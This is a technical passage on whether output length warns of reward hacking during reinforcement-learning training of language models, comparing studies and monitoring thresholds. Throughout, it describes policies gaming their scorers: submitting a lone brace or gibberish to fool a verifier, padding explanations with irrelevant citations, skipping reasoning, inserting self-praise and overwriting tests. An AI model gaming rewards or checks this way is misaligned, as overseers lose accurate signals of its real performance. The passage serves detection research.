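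An alarm for growth in output length would have sounded while the proxy reward was falling, when the policy wasn't exploiting it. The alarm would have cleared when the outputs got shorter, just as the policy settled into skipping the reasoning. Someone who saw the long outputs disappear and the reward recover might have concluded that the problem had gone away.

The researchers responded with a penalty for outputs under 600 characters and a KL penalty ten times as strong. The policy then repeated three or four sentences before giving its choice. As in the medical study, a minimum length brought back some of the missing text but not the behavior the researchers wanted. A length monitor would no longer show a collapse, but a measure of repetition would have caught the problem.

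The breakdown in reasoning would not have shown up in accuracy either. The researchers trained two other policies that had first learned from written examples of reasoning. One, trained with a variant of GRPO called DAPO, kept producing coherent explanations. The other, trained with Dr. GRPO, gradually cut its reasoning down to superficial claims, such as preferring an idea for being "more recent" when neither description had a date. Both chose the better idea in 71.35% of test pairs. The policy trained without the written examples, whose reasoning broke down, scored 72.73%.

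### One symbol or a long string of gibberish

Sometimes a single scorer has flaws that push length in opposite directions. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems with a two-stage verifier. A program first compared the final answer with the reference. Programs often reject correct answers in an unexpected format, so if the program found no match, a language model decided whether the two were equivalent.

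The researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier for this second stage, which made it better at judging a fixed set of answers. But during training, the policy learned two ways to get wrong answers accepted. It gave either a single symbol, such as an opening brace, as the final answer or a long string of random characters. In one case the correct answer was 0.3 and the policy submitted only a brace. The verifier's reasoning treated the brace as a set containing 0.3, and the verifier accepted it.

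To measure the true reward, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. The two rewards diverged after about 450 iterations. In repeat experiments, they diverged around step 400 on another mathematics dataset and around step 200 on general science questions. The policy trained on science questions scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test, compared with 36.4% for the model it started from and 41.4% for a policy trained with the program alone.

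Both exploits can be hard to detect from total output length. Suppose a normal output has 800 tokens, including a 5-token final answer. If 10% of outputs switch to a one-token final answer and another 5% switch to one made of 100 tokens of gibberish, with reasoning length unchanged, the average output grows by about 4 tokens, or 0.5%. The average final answer grows from 5 tokens to more than 9, so logging its length separately would reveal the gibberish. The one-token answers would still be hard to notice, because many correct answers in mathematics are a single digit.

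Comparing each accepted answer with its reference works better. A brace shares no characters with 0.3, and a string of several hundred characters can't plausibly be equivalent to a four-digit number. The two-stage design also makes it easy to track the share of accepted answers that the program rejected and only the language model passed. Some of these will be correct answers in an unusual format, but a sudden rise is a good reason to read a few.

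Testing the verifier beforehand would not have shown how output length would change. The researchers tried 13 kinds of worthless answer on 471 problems. The fine-tuned verifier accepted 29.5% of the nearly empty answers, 10.6% of the random strings, 11.5% of single words such as "Correct," and 35.0% of those that began by asserting they were right. These answers ranged from 1 to 1,000 characters.

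The test also did not predict whether a policy would find the flaws. Before fine-tuning, the same verifier accepted 23.6% of the nearly empty answers and 20.8% of the random strings, but a policy trained with it showed no exploitation. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to find the flaws. A different kind of verifier, which gives a verdict without writing any reasoning, accepted almost none of the worthless answers. The proxy and true rewards of a policy trained with that verifier stayed within 0.004 of each other through step 550.

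### Padding inside explanations that got shorter

In each of these cases, at least part of the output changed noticeably in length. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied an exploit that added no visible length. They could also compute the true reward exactly, so their results don't depend on a judge.

The policy, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, explained the decisions of an access-control system. The system allows or blocks each request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data. There are only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can compute exactly which features determined each decision.

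A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values fixes the decision, whatever values the other features take. It is a minimal reason if removing any feature from it makes it insufficient. A good explanation cites a complete minimal reason and little else. The true reward therefore combines precision P, the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and recall C, the share of the best-matching minimal reason that the explanation cites:

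true reward = 2PC / (P + C)

with deductions for overlong text and for stating the wrong decision.

The researchers then trained policies on flawed versions of this reward while recording the true one. One version, the sufficiency proxy, checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to fix the decision. Citing everything always passes this check. In one output from the end of training, the policy cited eight features when only three mattered. Precision was 0.375 and recall was 1, so the true reward was 0.55, while the proxy reward was 1.

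After 150 steps, the first policy trained this way scored 0.940 on the proxy for new cases, while its true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. A second seed ended at 0.639. Another flawed reward, which measured recall but ignored precision, led to the same kind of padding and a true reward of 0.692. Policies trained on the exact reward improved to 0.838 and 0.905.

The table shows 10 of the 15 runs. All started from the same model, with a true reward of 0.731. The word and citation figures are averages over the first and last 20 steps.

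| Reward used in training | Final true reward | Words per explanation | Change in words | Features cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency, first seed | 0.667 | 65 → 57 | −12% | 6.0 → 7.5 |
| Sufficiency, second seed | 0.639 | 68 → 58 | −15% | 5.1 → 8.6 |
| Recall only | 0.692 | 70 → 60 | −14% | 6.1 → 7.4 |
| Exact, first seed | 0.838 | 65 → 54 | −17% | 5.3 → 3.9 |
| Exact, second seed | 0.905 | 67 → 50 | −25% | 4.0 → 3.8 |
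| Outdated rules, first seed | 0.875 | 62 → 41 | −34% | 5.0 → 3.3 |
| Outdated rules, second seed | 0.840 | 66 → 37 | −44% | 4.1 → 4.5 |
| Language-model judge | 0.865 | 70 → 51 | −27% | 5.3 → 4.2 |
| Decision only | 0.714 | 73 → 54 | −26% | 6.2 → 4.6 |
| 30% random errors in citations | 0.641 | 66 → 71 | +8% | 5.1 → 4.5 |

The explanations got shorter in all three padded runs, but also in the healthy ones, and the largest reduction came in a run that improved. The explanations got longer only in a run with a randomly unreliable reward. That run lost quality, but not by exploiting a flaw.

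Making the alarm respond to shortening as well as growth would not have helped here. An alarm set at a 20% change in length in either direction would have sounded in 8 of the 15 runs, including 6 that improved, but in none of the 3 with padding.

Among the runs in the table whose outputs shortened, the three padded runs shortened least, and the sufficiency policies ended 3 and 8 words longer than the matching policies trained on the exact reward. This pattern is too faint to use as a warning, because the averages for the first 20 steps range from 61 to 73 words even though every run began with the same model. A team with an imperfect reward also has no exact-reward run for comparison.

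### Why counting citations worked

The padded runs ended with 7.4 to 8.6 cited features per explanation, and none of the other 12 ended above 5.4. Arunkumar and colleagues report that citation counts in both sufficiency runs moved outside the range of all the other runs within the first third of training. They had predicted before the first sufficiency run that citations would rise.

The number of citations tracks the exploit directly, because the sufficiency proxy doesn't penalize irrelevant features. Word count tracks it only if each extra feature makes the explanation longer, and naming a feature may take only a word or two. For example, "The intern sent an email" becomes "the unauthenticated intern sent an email containing credentials," and the policy can offset the added words by explaining less elsewhere. In the second sufficiency run, the average number of words per cited feature fell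 from about 13 to 7, compared with a fall from about 17 to 13 in the matching exact-reward run.

The training setup also discouraged longer explanations. The prompt asked for two to four sentences, the policy could write at most 220 tokens, and the reward penalized overlong text. Under limits like these, a policy that pads its explanation has to leave out other words.

Citation counts can miss problems too. They fell in the run that rewarded only the decision, even though the proxy reached its maximum almost immediately and the true reward failed to improve. In that run, all the outputs in a group usually got the same score, so the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. The share of groups with identical scores would have revealed the problem. In a later experiment with another model, citations rose by 1.4 per explanation without a measurable loss of true reward, so a rise in citations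 can also be a false alarm.

A padded output can still get a good quality score. When the researchers tested the first sufficiency policy on real access-control rules, it had the highest combined precision and recall of the six models they compared, at 0.779. But it had cited nearly everything, and its precision of 0.702 was among the lowest. Citing too much lowers the combined score less when many of the features matter, so the team needs to look at precision separately.

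### Can surface measures keep up?

In the 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang and colleagues compare tracking individual features such as length and formatting to a game of "whack-a-mole." They accept that these features provide "actionable diagnostics for known vulnerabilities," but consider the approach unsustainable because policies keep finding new exploits. They expect stronger policies to move from exploiting surface features to inventing reasoning, then to exploiting the judge's weaknesses, and finally to manipulating the tests or tools that produce the score. Editing a test file, for example, may take no more text than fixing the program.

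The medical study supports this objection. Within 140 steps, one policy had shortened its answers, stopped searching and begun changing language. A team that added a measure only after seeing each exploit would have had no measure for the next one.

Wang and colleagues prefer to examine the policy or the reward model directly. One method measures the size of the activations in the policy's final layer, which drops when the policy begins to ignore the prompt. It adds little computation but requires access to those activations. Another method changes either the formatting or the meaning of an output and compares how strongly the scorer reacts to each change. They consider KL divergence an inadequate substitute because it does not show whether a change is harmful. A policy can become more flattering with only a small increase in KL divergence.

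According to the survey's comparison of detectors, each of these methods also catches only certain problems, such as sudden changes in behavior or ignoring the input. A team therefore has to combine incomplete measures, and length is the easiest to include. In the medical run, tracking it would have led the team to check the answers well before the searches stopped.

Length is useful as an early warning only if the team does not treat a silent alarm as evidence that the run is healthy. If 10% of runs exploit the reward, and a length alarm sounds in 40% of those and 20% of healthy runs, then when it stays silent, the chance of exploitation falls only from 10% to about 8%.

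The team can reduce the blind spots by identifying what the scorer doesn't check and counting it. Some of these measures suit many kinds of training, and others only one task.

| What the scorer doesn't check | What to record alongside length |
|---|---|
| Whether the answer covers enough | Claims per answer; the 10th percentile of answer length |
| Whether the policy used its sources | Searches per question; share of outputs with none |
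| Whether the explanation has any content | Reasoning tokens; repeated sentences |
| Whether the final answer resembles the reference | Length relative to the reference; share accepted only by the model-based verifier |
| Whether every cited reason matters | Reasons cited; words per reason |
| Anything beyond a result that nearly every output gets right | Share of groups with identical scores |

Most of these checks need only a few lines of code. Counting claims requires a model to split the answer into separate claims, but a claim-based reward already does that. The checks will still miss exploits that nobody anticipated, so the team also needs to read some high-scoring outputs even when every curve looks normal.

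Wang and colleagues also warn that training can corrupt any measure that affects it. A length curve that a team only monitors does not affect the policy's updates, but once the team adds a minimum length or a length penalty, the policy learns to satisfy it and the curve becomes much less informative about anything else. The forecasting policy, for example, met its 600-character minimum by repeating itself. After adding a length term to the reward, a team should therefore rely more on measures outside the reward, such as repetition or the number of searches.

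## Whether length moves first and separates bad runs from good ones

In the medical run with the strong checker, answer length collapsed too late to warn that the policy was learning to satisfy the checker, but early enough to warn that the policy would stop searching. Anyone who claims that length moves first therefore has to specify which event it precedes, and use a measure other than length to determine when that event happened.

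### A reproducible date for the onset

Wang and colleagues worked out such a rule for CHERRL, the environment in which they planted known biases in a judge. One judge scores each output against the rubric, and this score is the clean reward. Another judge checks only for the planted feature, such as self-praise, and returns b = 1 if it finds the feature and b = 0 if it doesn't. The policy trains on

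proxy reward = clean reward + 0.5b

The rule combines two measurements from each training step t. The reward gap G(t) is the average difference between the proxy and clean rewards over all outputs. The shortcut prevalence M(t) is the percentage of top-scoring outputs, those with a proxy reward of at least 0.99, in which a pattern-matching program finds the planted feature. The researchers leave M(t) blank at steps with fewer than 20 such outputs. They average each series over five steps centered on t and define

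onset = min { t : G̃(t) ≥ g and M̃(t) ≥ m }

where the tildes mark the smoothed values. No single pair of thresholds is obviously right, so they combine three values of g (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four values of m (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). The most common of the 12 resulting steps is the onset, and the earliest and latest give a range.

| Task | Planted preference | Onset (step) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
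| Medical questions | Polite or reassuring closings | 68 | 68–79 |
| Medical questions | Specific words | 91 | 91–95 |
| Instruction following | Specific words | 116 | 115–161 |
| Instruction following | Three-part format | 301 | 301–443 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 |

The ranges limit how precisely anyone can state a lead time. In the format run, an alarm at step 350 would come 49 steps after the most common date and 93 steps before the latest one.

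This onset marks when a shortcut becomes common, which may not be when quality falls. Since b is always 0 or 1, the gap is half the share of outputs with the planted feature, so a gap of 0.08 means that 16% of outputs have it. Neither condition requires the clean reward to drop. The policy that began exploiting the tone bias at step 68 finished with 43.2 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, compared with 42.8 for the model it started from and 47.4 for a policy trained without the bias. Exploitation prevented most of the possible improvement but did not leave the policy worse than before. A test of length should therefore report the lead time to the onset separately from the lead time to a stall or fall in the clean reward.

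The size of the planted bonus can also change the onset step. In the format runs with bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, the shortcut reached 20% prevalence at steps 171, 171 and 169, but the onset came at steps 316, 301 and 262. A fixed gap threshold would explain this, because a gap of 0.08 requires the feature in 27% of outputs when the bonus is 0.3 but in only 8% when it is 1.0. Lead times from runs with different bonuses are therefore hard to compare.

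Onsets tended to come earlier when the planted feature was already more associated with good answers. Over the first 60 steps, the odds of finding the tone feature were about the same in successful and unsuccessful outputs (an odds ratio of 1.02). For self-praise in instruction following, the odds were about half as high in successful outputs as in unsuccessful ones, and the onset came 410 steps later. Six runs are too few to establish the pattern, but if it holds, it would make length monitoring harder. If longer answers are better early in training, a policy should start exploiting a judge's length bias quickly, leaving few steps before the onset to measure a baseline.

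### Ahead of the exploit, or only ahead of its threshold

An alarm can come before a formal onset even if length never moves before the exploit. Suppose honest outputs keep an average length of L₀, exploiting outputs average L₁, and a share p of outputs exploit the reward. The overall average is then

L₀ + p(L₁ − L₀)

It starts to change when p does. Any lead over the onset exists only because the onset rule waits until p is fairly large.

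How early length gives a warning depends on how much exploiting outputs differ in length from honest ones. With the fixed set of 64 prompts in the earlier example, the standard error was 22 tokens on a mean of 1,200, so a change of three standard errors is 5.5%. If exploiting outputs are half as long as honest ones, the average changes by that much once 11% of outputs exploit the reward, a little before CHERRL's lowest gap threshold. If they are 10% longer, the share has to reach 55%, far beyond the onset. If they are 5% longer, the average never changes by 5.5%, even if every output exploits the reward. A sentence of self-praise at the end of a 400-token answer could easily add no more than 5%.

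For length to move before the exploit appears, the length of honest outputs would have to change first. For example, answers might grow longer for some other reason, giving the policy more chances to produce a phrase the judge overvalues. Testing this requires labeling outputs as honest or exploiting and tracking the length of each group separately.

Wang and colleagues published no such curves for the CHERRL runs, but their appendices contain some indirect evidence. They had several automated auditors read the training logs, date the exploitation and describe it. For four of the six exploited runs, at least one auditor cited growing length or wordiness. These auditors' dates ranged from 302 steps before the onset to 102 steps after it. The descriptions are explanations written by language models, so they suggest that outputs grew but do not establish when.

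The earliest of those alarms came from an auditor built on Claude Haiku, which cited length inflation at step 158 of the run on self-praise in medical answers, 302 steps before the onset at step 460. Counting every alarm before the onset as a success would include this one, though the policy may not yet have been exploiting the reward. An alarm at a randomly chosen step of a 500-step run would come before that onset 92% of the time. A fair count should treat an alarm as false if it comes more than a set number of steps, such as 50, before the onset.

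### A shortcut that leaves out the reasoning

Length is more likely to give early warning when the exploit removes most of the output and the damage takes time to spread. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers used GRPO to train a separate policy on each of ten easy, ten medium and ten hard mathematics problems, then tested each policy on other problems. A problem counted as hard if the starting model failed it in all eight attempts.

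The policy can learn from such a problem only when a later attempt happens to succeed. A single correct answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of about +2.65, so GRPO strongly reinforces whatever it contains, even if its reasoning is poor or missing. On one geometry problem, the policy wrote only the final answer, 40, in a box, and the program accepted it because the number was right.

Training on easy and medium problems usually preserved or improved accuracy elsewhere. Some hard problems helped too, but many sharply reduced accuracy, sometimes to below the starting model's level. This drop often came only after the harmful problems' effects had built up over many updates.

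A worked solution can take hundreds of tokens, while a boxed number takes a handful. When a policy switches from worked solutions to boxed numbers alone, its outputs should shrink as the shortcut spreads, possibly well before accuracy on other problems collapses. The drop in length would then give early warning of the loss of quality, but not of the exploit, because a policy that gives these short answers is already exploiting the reward.

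The change would be harder to see in a normal training run. If the policy cuts its answers to one prompt in 64 by 90%, and that prompt's answers had average length, the overall mean falls by only 1.4%. Comparing each prompt's answer length with its own baseline would show the drop clearly. Some harmful problems rewarded other mistakes, such as calculation errors or misunderstanding the question, which might not change length at all. KL divergence may detect more of these cases. In the researchers' example runs, the policy reached a high reward on the hard problem only by moving much further from the starting model than it did on the easy and medium ones.

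### An agent rule that includes length

The most direct test of an early warning comes from agents, which act in many steps. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained Qwen3 models with GRPO in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Completing a task earned 10 points. In some runs, the policy also had to predict what it would observe next, and each step added a small reward for a change in the accuracy of its prediction:

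prediction reward = λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

Here Φₜ is the accuracy at step t of the episode, from 0 to 1, and λ was usually 0.1. The intermediate terms cancel, so the sum over an episode is at most 0.1. But when every attempt in a group fails, these terms are almost all that distinguishes the attempts, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns tiny differences into full-sized advantages. The policy learned to repeat actions whose results were easy to predict. Its predictions became perfect, but its success rate fell to zero.

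Unlike in ordinary reward exploitation, the total reward fell along with success, because the policy gave up a chance at 10 points for at most 0.1. The normalization gave prediction more weight than the reward itself did. A team watching the reward curve would eventually have noticed the decline, so the value of another measure depends on how much sooner it could have revealed the problem.

Wang's warning rule has three conditions:

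- Entropy, which measures how varied the policy's choices are, has declined.
- Prediction accuracy has reached at least 0.95.
- Length has reached at least 0.95H, where H is the maximum.

Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs, froze them, and applied the rule once to 14 others. The rule flagged all three collapses in that set, 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance. It raised one alarm among the 11 runs that did not collapse, for a policy that was rewarded for stating confidence. A fuller evaluation later put that policy's success rate at 38.6%, below the 44.1% average of the ordinary GRPO runs, so the alarm may have been partly justified.

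These are good results from a very small sample. Exact 95% confidence intervals run from 29% to 100% for the share of collapses caught and from 0.2% to 41% for the share of healthy runs flagged. Both intervals assume independent runs, but the three collapses came from the same model and environment and differed only in group size or λ. Several other collapses finished after the evaluation date, and Wang didn't score the rule on them.

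The healthy runs were also an easy test. Three of them had no prediction reward or related training, and their policies apparently made no predictions, so the accuracy condition had nothing to measure. In three others, the accuracy condition alone would have kept the rule from triggering, because reported accuracy stayed between 0.49 and 0.64 in one, moved between 0.6 and 0.8 in another, and leveled off at 0.92 in the third.

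Length here means the number of actions in an episode, not tokens, with a limit of H = 50. An agent that finishes its task stops early, so a high average mostly reflects failure. If failed attempts run to the limit and successful ones take 20 actions, the average reaches 47.5 only when the success rate is about 8% or lower. Wang dated the collapse from the first check at which success fell to 6.5% or below and stayed there, so on these assumptions the length condition comes close to detecting the collapse itself.

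The rule could still trigger early because it uses a run's history, so its conditions don't all have to start at once. But an untrained policy that fails most tasks would also have long episodes, so a healthy run could meet the length condition near the start. Wang never tested the rule without the length condition, so it is unknown what length adds to the other two.

Entropy needs to be read alongside another metric, because it can also fall in good runs. It fell to 0.095 in a run that was succeeding, and to 0.04 in another just before success jumped from 28% to 59%. Prediction accuracy may be a sufficient second metric in this setting, because the flawed training signal rewards it directly. It serves the same purpose as the citation count in the access-control study.

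The alarm with the 13-step lead was correct but may have come too late. In the original run of the 4-billion-parameter model, success began falling around step 45 and reached zero at step 85. If the run with the 13-step lead declined similarly, its alarm came well after the decline began. Wang resumed a collapsed policy from a saved checkpoint with the harmful normalization removed, and it failed every task in 11 checks over the next 50 steps. In another run, gradually removing the prediction reward before the decline began prevented the collapse. A 13-step lead is therefore useful only if the team also has a checkpoint from before the decline.

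In another failure in the same study, responses got shorter instead of longer. Wang trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reproduce correct predictions through an added loss, with no reward for prediction. Two of three seeds collapsed. In the one for which Wang reports tokens, the response at each step shrank from 179 tokens to 36. Episodes did not stay near the limit, so the warning rule would not apply. The third seed also fell to zero success for a while, then recovered and finished at 85%. Token counts might have flagged the collapse, but reward exploitation didn't cause it, and the reported figures don't show whether responses shortened before or after success fell.

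### The same growth under good and bad judges

An early change in length is a useful warning only if it differs between good and bad runs. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained runs that are useful to compare because they changed the judge and kept most of the training recipe fixed. They trained Qwen3 policies with GRPO on rubric-scored questions about medicine, finance and law, with no KL penalty and a 5,000-token limit. Three stronger models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) then scored the trained policies.

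On PRBench, the finance and law benchmark, outputs grew longer under every training judge. The average rose from about 2,400 tokens in finance and 1,900 in law to near 4,900 in both. By then, between 35% and 96% of the outputs in a run hit the limit. If a run with 35% truncation averaged 4,900 tokens, its finished outputs averaged about 4,850, which would mean the policy had learned to stop just short of the limit.

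The final scores still differed. In finance, the starting model scored 0.23, and the eight trained policies ended between 0.34 and 0.46. In law, the starting model scored 0.30, and the seven trained policies ended between 0.37 and 0.43. If a team had classed the two weakest finance runs, at 0.34 and 0.38, as bad and the other six as good, an alarm for doubled length would have gone off in all eight.

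Truncation might have separated bad runs from good ones better than average length did. In the finance run that scored 0.38, truncation rose from 9% to 96%, so its judge may have encouraged a style that was more affected by the length limit. Average length would have hidden this difference because it was near the cap. One run isn't enough to establish the pattern, though.

The rise in scores also does not prove that all the PRBench growth was harmless. The stronger judges may share a preference for detail, and Plesner and colleagues did not test specifically for reward exploitation. They warn that their length data "do not distinguish useful elaboration from verbosity incentives or reward exploitation."

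The logs showed little or slow growth in output length in the runs with the worst results on medical questions. When the training judge was Qwen3-8B, the 8-billion-parameter policy's score on the full mix of questions fell from 0.33 before training to 0.11. The two smaller policies also fell far below their starting scores. The researchers did not find the cause. An alarm for longer outputs would probably have missed these runs and gone off throughout the more successful PRBench runs.

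Another weak judge, LFM2-24B, agreed with the stronger models on only about half of the rubric criteria. When the 1.7-billion-parameter policy was trained with this judge, its average output fell from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token at step 49. Its score fell from 0.29 before training to 0.03 at the end. An alarm for a sharp drop in length would have easily caught this collapse. The 8-billion-parameter policy trained with the same judge scored 0.34, almost the same as before training, so the judge alone did not determine the outcome.

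Plesner and colleagues ran no controlled repeats with different random seeds, so some of the gaps between judges may be due to chance. The growth is harder to attribute to chance, because it appeared under every judge in both PRBench domains.

### The cases side by side

The table puts these results beside the two studies of exploits that shortened outputs or barely affected their length.

| Case | Change in length | Known order of events | Number of runs | Was length the exploited feature? |
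|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong medical checker (Ji and colleagues) | Answers two thirds shorter | Checker's reward leveled off, length fell, searches dropped, language changed | One seed | No, the checker favored answers without risky claims |
| Sufficiency reward (Arunkumar and colleagues) | 12% to 15% shorter; healthy runs shrank more | Citations rose within the first third; length gave no distinct sign | Two seeds | No, the program ignored needless citations |
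| Planted judge biases (Wang and colleagues) | No curves; auditors cited growth in four runs | Onsets at steps 68 to 478 | Six exploited runs, one per setting | No |
| One hard problem (*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*) | Much shorter if the policy skips its reasoning | Test accuracy often collapsed only late in training | Ten hard problems, each trained separately | No, the program checked only the answer |
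| Prediction reward for agents (Wang) | Episodes reached the 50-action limit | Combined rule sounded 73, 53 and 13 steps before collapse | Three held-out collapses | No |
| Added prediction loss (Wang) | 179 to 36 tokens per action | Success collapsed by about step 20; shortening undated | Two of three seeds collapsed; tokens reported for one | No reward for prediction |
| PRBench judges (Plesner and colleagues) | About doubled, to near the limit | No onset measured | 15 pairings of judge and domain | Unknown |
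| Qwen3-8B as medical judge (Plesner and colleagues) | Little or slow growth | Final scores fell; timing unknown | Three policy sizes | Unknown |
| LFM2-24B as judge of the smallest policy (Plesner and colleagues) | 808 tokens to about one | Length collapsed between steps 9 and 49; loss of quality undated | One | Unknown |

Only in the medical checker case did length alone give a warning at a known point in training before a later problem, and that warning came after the first sign of exploitation. The agent rule also gave warnings at known points, but it combined length with two other measures. In the remaining cases, either length failed to separate good runs from bad ones, or the change in length has no date to compare with when the damage occurred.

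The cases are also a poor sample for estimating error rates. Researchers are more likely to describe a run when something striking happened, such as a drop to one token. Exploited runs with ordinary length curves and healthy runs whose outputs doubled attract less attention. A team therefore can't estimate how often its own alarm will be right by counting rows in the table.

### Using 325 recorded runs to measure the error rates

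A large set of runs recorded in the same way would give better estimates. Deng and colleagues assembled one for SimHack, their method for predicting when exploitation will take over. It covers 325 runs on programming problems, with 33 training recipes, two loopholes, and Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. For every step, they recorded the outputs, the rewards, and which outputs a detector flagged as exploiting a loophole. The set contains more than 19.3 million outputs, or roughly 260 per step, and they plan to release it.

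SimHack simulates training without using output length. For each programming problem, it keeps estimates of how likely the policy is to solve it correctly, exploit a loophole or do something else. It samples a batch from these probabilities and updates them using rules learned from real runs. Updates also carry over between problems, since learning to exploit one can make the policy exploit others. Repeating the simulation gives a range for when exploitation might begin under an untried training recipe.

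Deng and colleagues define the onset as the first step at which at least half the outputs exploit a loophole. After learning from ten runs of the smaller model, SimHack predicted the median onset of eight new recipes for the larger model with an average error of 11.3%. Predicting the median onset of five real runs from five other runs of the same recipe gave an error of 23.5%. For a median onset at step 200, these errors would be about 23 and 47 steps.

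These errors provide a baseline for judging length as a warning. A team with a good forecast could inspect the run shortly before the expected onset, regardless of output length. A length alarm is worth having if it works better than that schedule, or if it catches runs where exploitation starts unusually early.

The saved outputs would make the following test possible without any new training:

1. Count the tokens in every output and compute the length curves for each run, keeping exploiting and honest outputs separate.
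2. Choose an alarm rule using some recipes, freeze it, and apply it to the others.
3. Record the first alarm in each run and its distance from two events: exploitation in 10% of outputs and exploitation in 50%.
4. Count an alarm as a hit only if it comes within a fixed window before the event, and report the share of exploited runs caught, the share of alarms that were right, and the full spread of lead times.
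5. Compare the results with an alarm set for a fixed step and with a small random sample of outputs sent to the exploit detector.

The 10% event is important because setting the onset at 50% makes any monitor's warning look earlier. By then, exploitation may already have been obvious for many steps to anyone reading the outputs. The separate curves would also show whether length moves first, meaning that honest outputs change length before the first exploits spread.

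A run that ends before half its outputs exploit a loophole isn't necessarily healthy, since it might have crossed that line later. The team should therefore measure the false alarm rate on matching runs with the loopholes closed, and may have to train some of these. Runs of the same recipe also resemble one another, so the team should compute error bars by resampling whole recipes. With 33 recipes, the estimates would still be much tighter than those from three collapses.

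The answer would apply most directly to small models that exploit tests in programming tasks. A policy that overwrites a test may write less code than one that solves the problem, while a reward model with a length bias gives a policy more reward for writing more. The alarm could therefore need to trigger on shorter output in the first case and longer output in the second, so RLHF would require its own set of runs, with an independent judge to determine when quality starts to fall.

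## Choosing alarm thresholds

Until someone runs that test, a team that monitors length has to set its own alarm threshold. Practitioners have published several thresholds, but almost none with a record of how often the alarms were correct.

### Published thresholds

Von Csefalvay's guides give the most specific thresholds. They suggest investigating when mean output length moves more than 30% from its level before reinforcement learning, or when the variance moves more than 50%. The accompanying script prints a warning only when the mean falls below half the baseline or rises above double. A later guide to GRPO adds a warning for when the standard deviation of lengths within a group drops below 10 tokens. It also claims that a strong trend in mean length "almost always indicates reward hacking," though DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a famous counterexample. The guides give no data for these thresholds,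 or for the claim that length often changes hundreds of steps before more obvious failures.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) is a book based on runs on one or a few GPUs. In chapter 114, Verma claims that most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve breaks, but doesn't list the lead times behind that range. The chapter's five signals are entropy, the reward and its spread, KL divergence, gradient norm (the size of the update) and the rate of badly formatted outputs; length is not included. Two chapters later, Verma describes median length climbing while correctness stalls, typically between steps 100 and 200, but gives no threshold.

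| Source | Alarm | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| von Csefalvay | Mean length 30% from baseline; script warns below half or above double | Rule of thumb |
| von Csefalvay | Variance of length 50% from baseline | Rule of thumb |
| von Csefalvay | More than 20% of outputs truncated | Rule of thumb |
| von Csefalvay | Standard deviation within a group below 10 tokens | Rule of thumb |
| Lambert | Length keeps increasing; no number | Labeled illustrative |
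| Verma | Median length rises while correctness stalls; no number | Experience with his own runs |
| A published script | Correlation between reward and length above 0.7 | Rule of thumb |

Some of these rules overlap. If every output grows by the same proportion, growth of 22% raises the variance by 50%, so the variance rule fires before the 30% rule. How easily the 10-token rule fires depends on the task. In the illustrative batch from earlier, lengths within a prompt have a standard deviation of about 500 tokens, so the rule would fire only after that variation had almost disappeared. For a policy that answers with one word, it would fire all the time.

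Thresholds for other signals don't transfer well between sources either. Verma treats a fall in entropy from about 0.4 to below 0.05 as a sign of collapse and sets the alarm to trigger when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. The monitoring library described in rlwatch's *Detectors* warns by default when entropy stays below 1.0 for 50 steps, so it would flag a run that held steady at Verma's starting level. For KL divergence, Verma's limit is about 0.5, while Lambert considers a gradual rise to between 2 and 5 healthy. They may be calculating it differently, per token or per output, but someone couldn't tell that from the number alone. Verma presents these thresholds as starting points rather than universal values.

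The runs described in earlier sections allow a rough test of the two thresholds for mean length.

| Run | Length before → after | 30% change | Half or double | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT reward model | 100 → 230 tokens | Alarm | Alarm | Nearly all the reward gain came from length |
| Stack reward model | 203 → 257 tokens | Silent | Silent | Almost half the gain came from length |
| Qwen3-8B, plain GRPO on chat | 1,171 → 2,343 tokens | Alarm | Alarm | Quality improved |
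| Strong medical checker | 394 → 130 characters | Alarm | Alarm | Exploited |
| Sufficiency reward, second seed | 68 → 58 words | Silent | Silent | Exploited |
| Outdated rules, second seed | 66 → 37 words | Alarm | Silent | Quality improved |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, correct outputs | 621 → 4,965 characters | Alarm | Alarm | Accuracy rose |

Neither threshold separates the good runs from the bad ones. These cases were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate error rates, but they show that neither threshold works unchanged across tasks.

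### Four kinds of alarm

In the formulas below, xₜ is the mean length on the fixed prompt set at step t, x₀ is its baseline, and s is the standard error of xₜ.

The simplest alarm fires after a fixed percentage change:

|xₜ/x₀ − 1| > c

A percentage threshold catches large changes without an estimate of the noise, but it doesn't adjust for how precisely length is measured. With a mean of 1,200 tokens, a 30% change is about 4 standard errors on a batch of 64 new prompts but 16 on the fixed set, so a 30% alarm on the fixed set misses many smaller changes that the team has measured reliably. The threshold also treats increases and decreases unequally, since length can rise by 200% but can't fall by more than 100%. Using |ln(xₜ/x₀)| instead, where xₜ is the current mean length and x₀ is the baseline, puts halving and doubling at the same distance from the baseline.

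Smoothing can make this alarm very slow. Von Csefalvay's script compares the baseline with the average of the last 50 logged values. If outputs suddenly become 2.5 times as long, that average takes 34 logged values to pass double the baseline. If the trainer logs every ten steps, the alarm comes about 340 steps late.

Control limits set the threshold in standard errors:

|xₜ − x₀| > 3s

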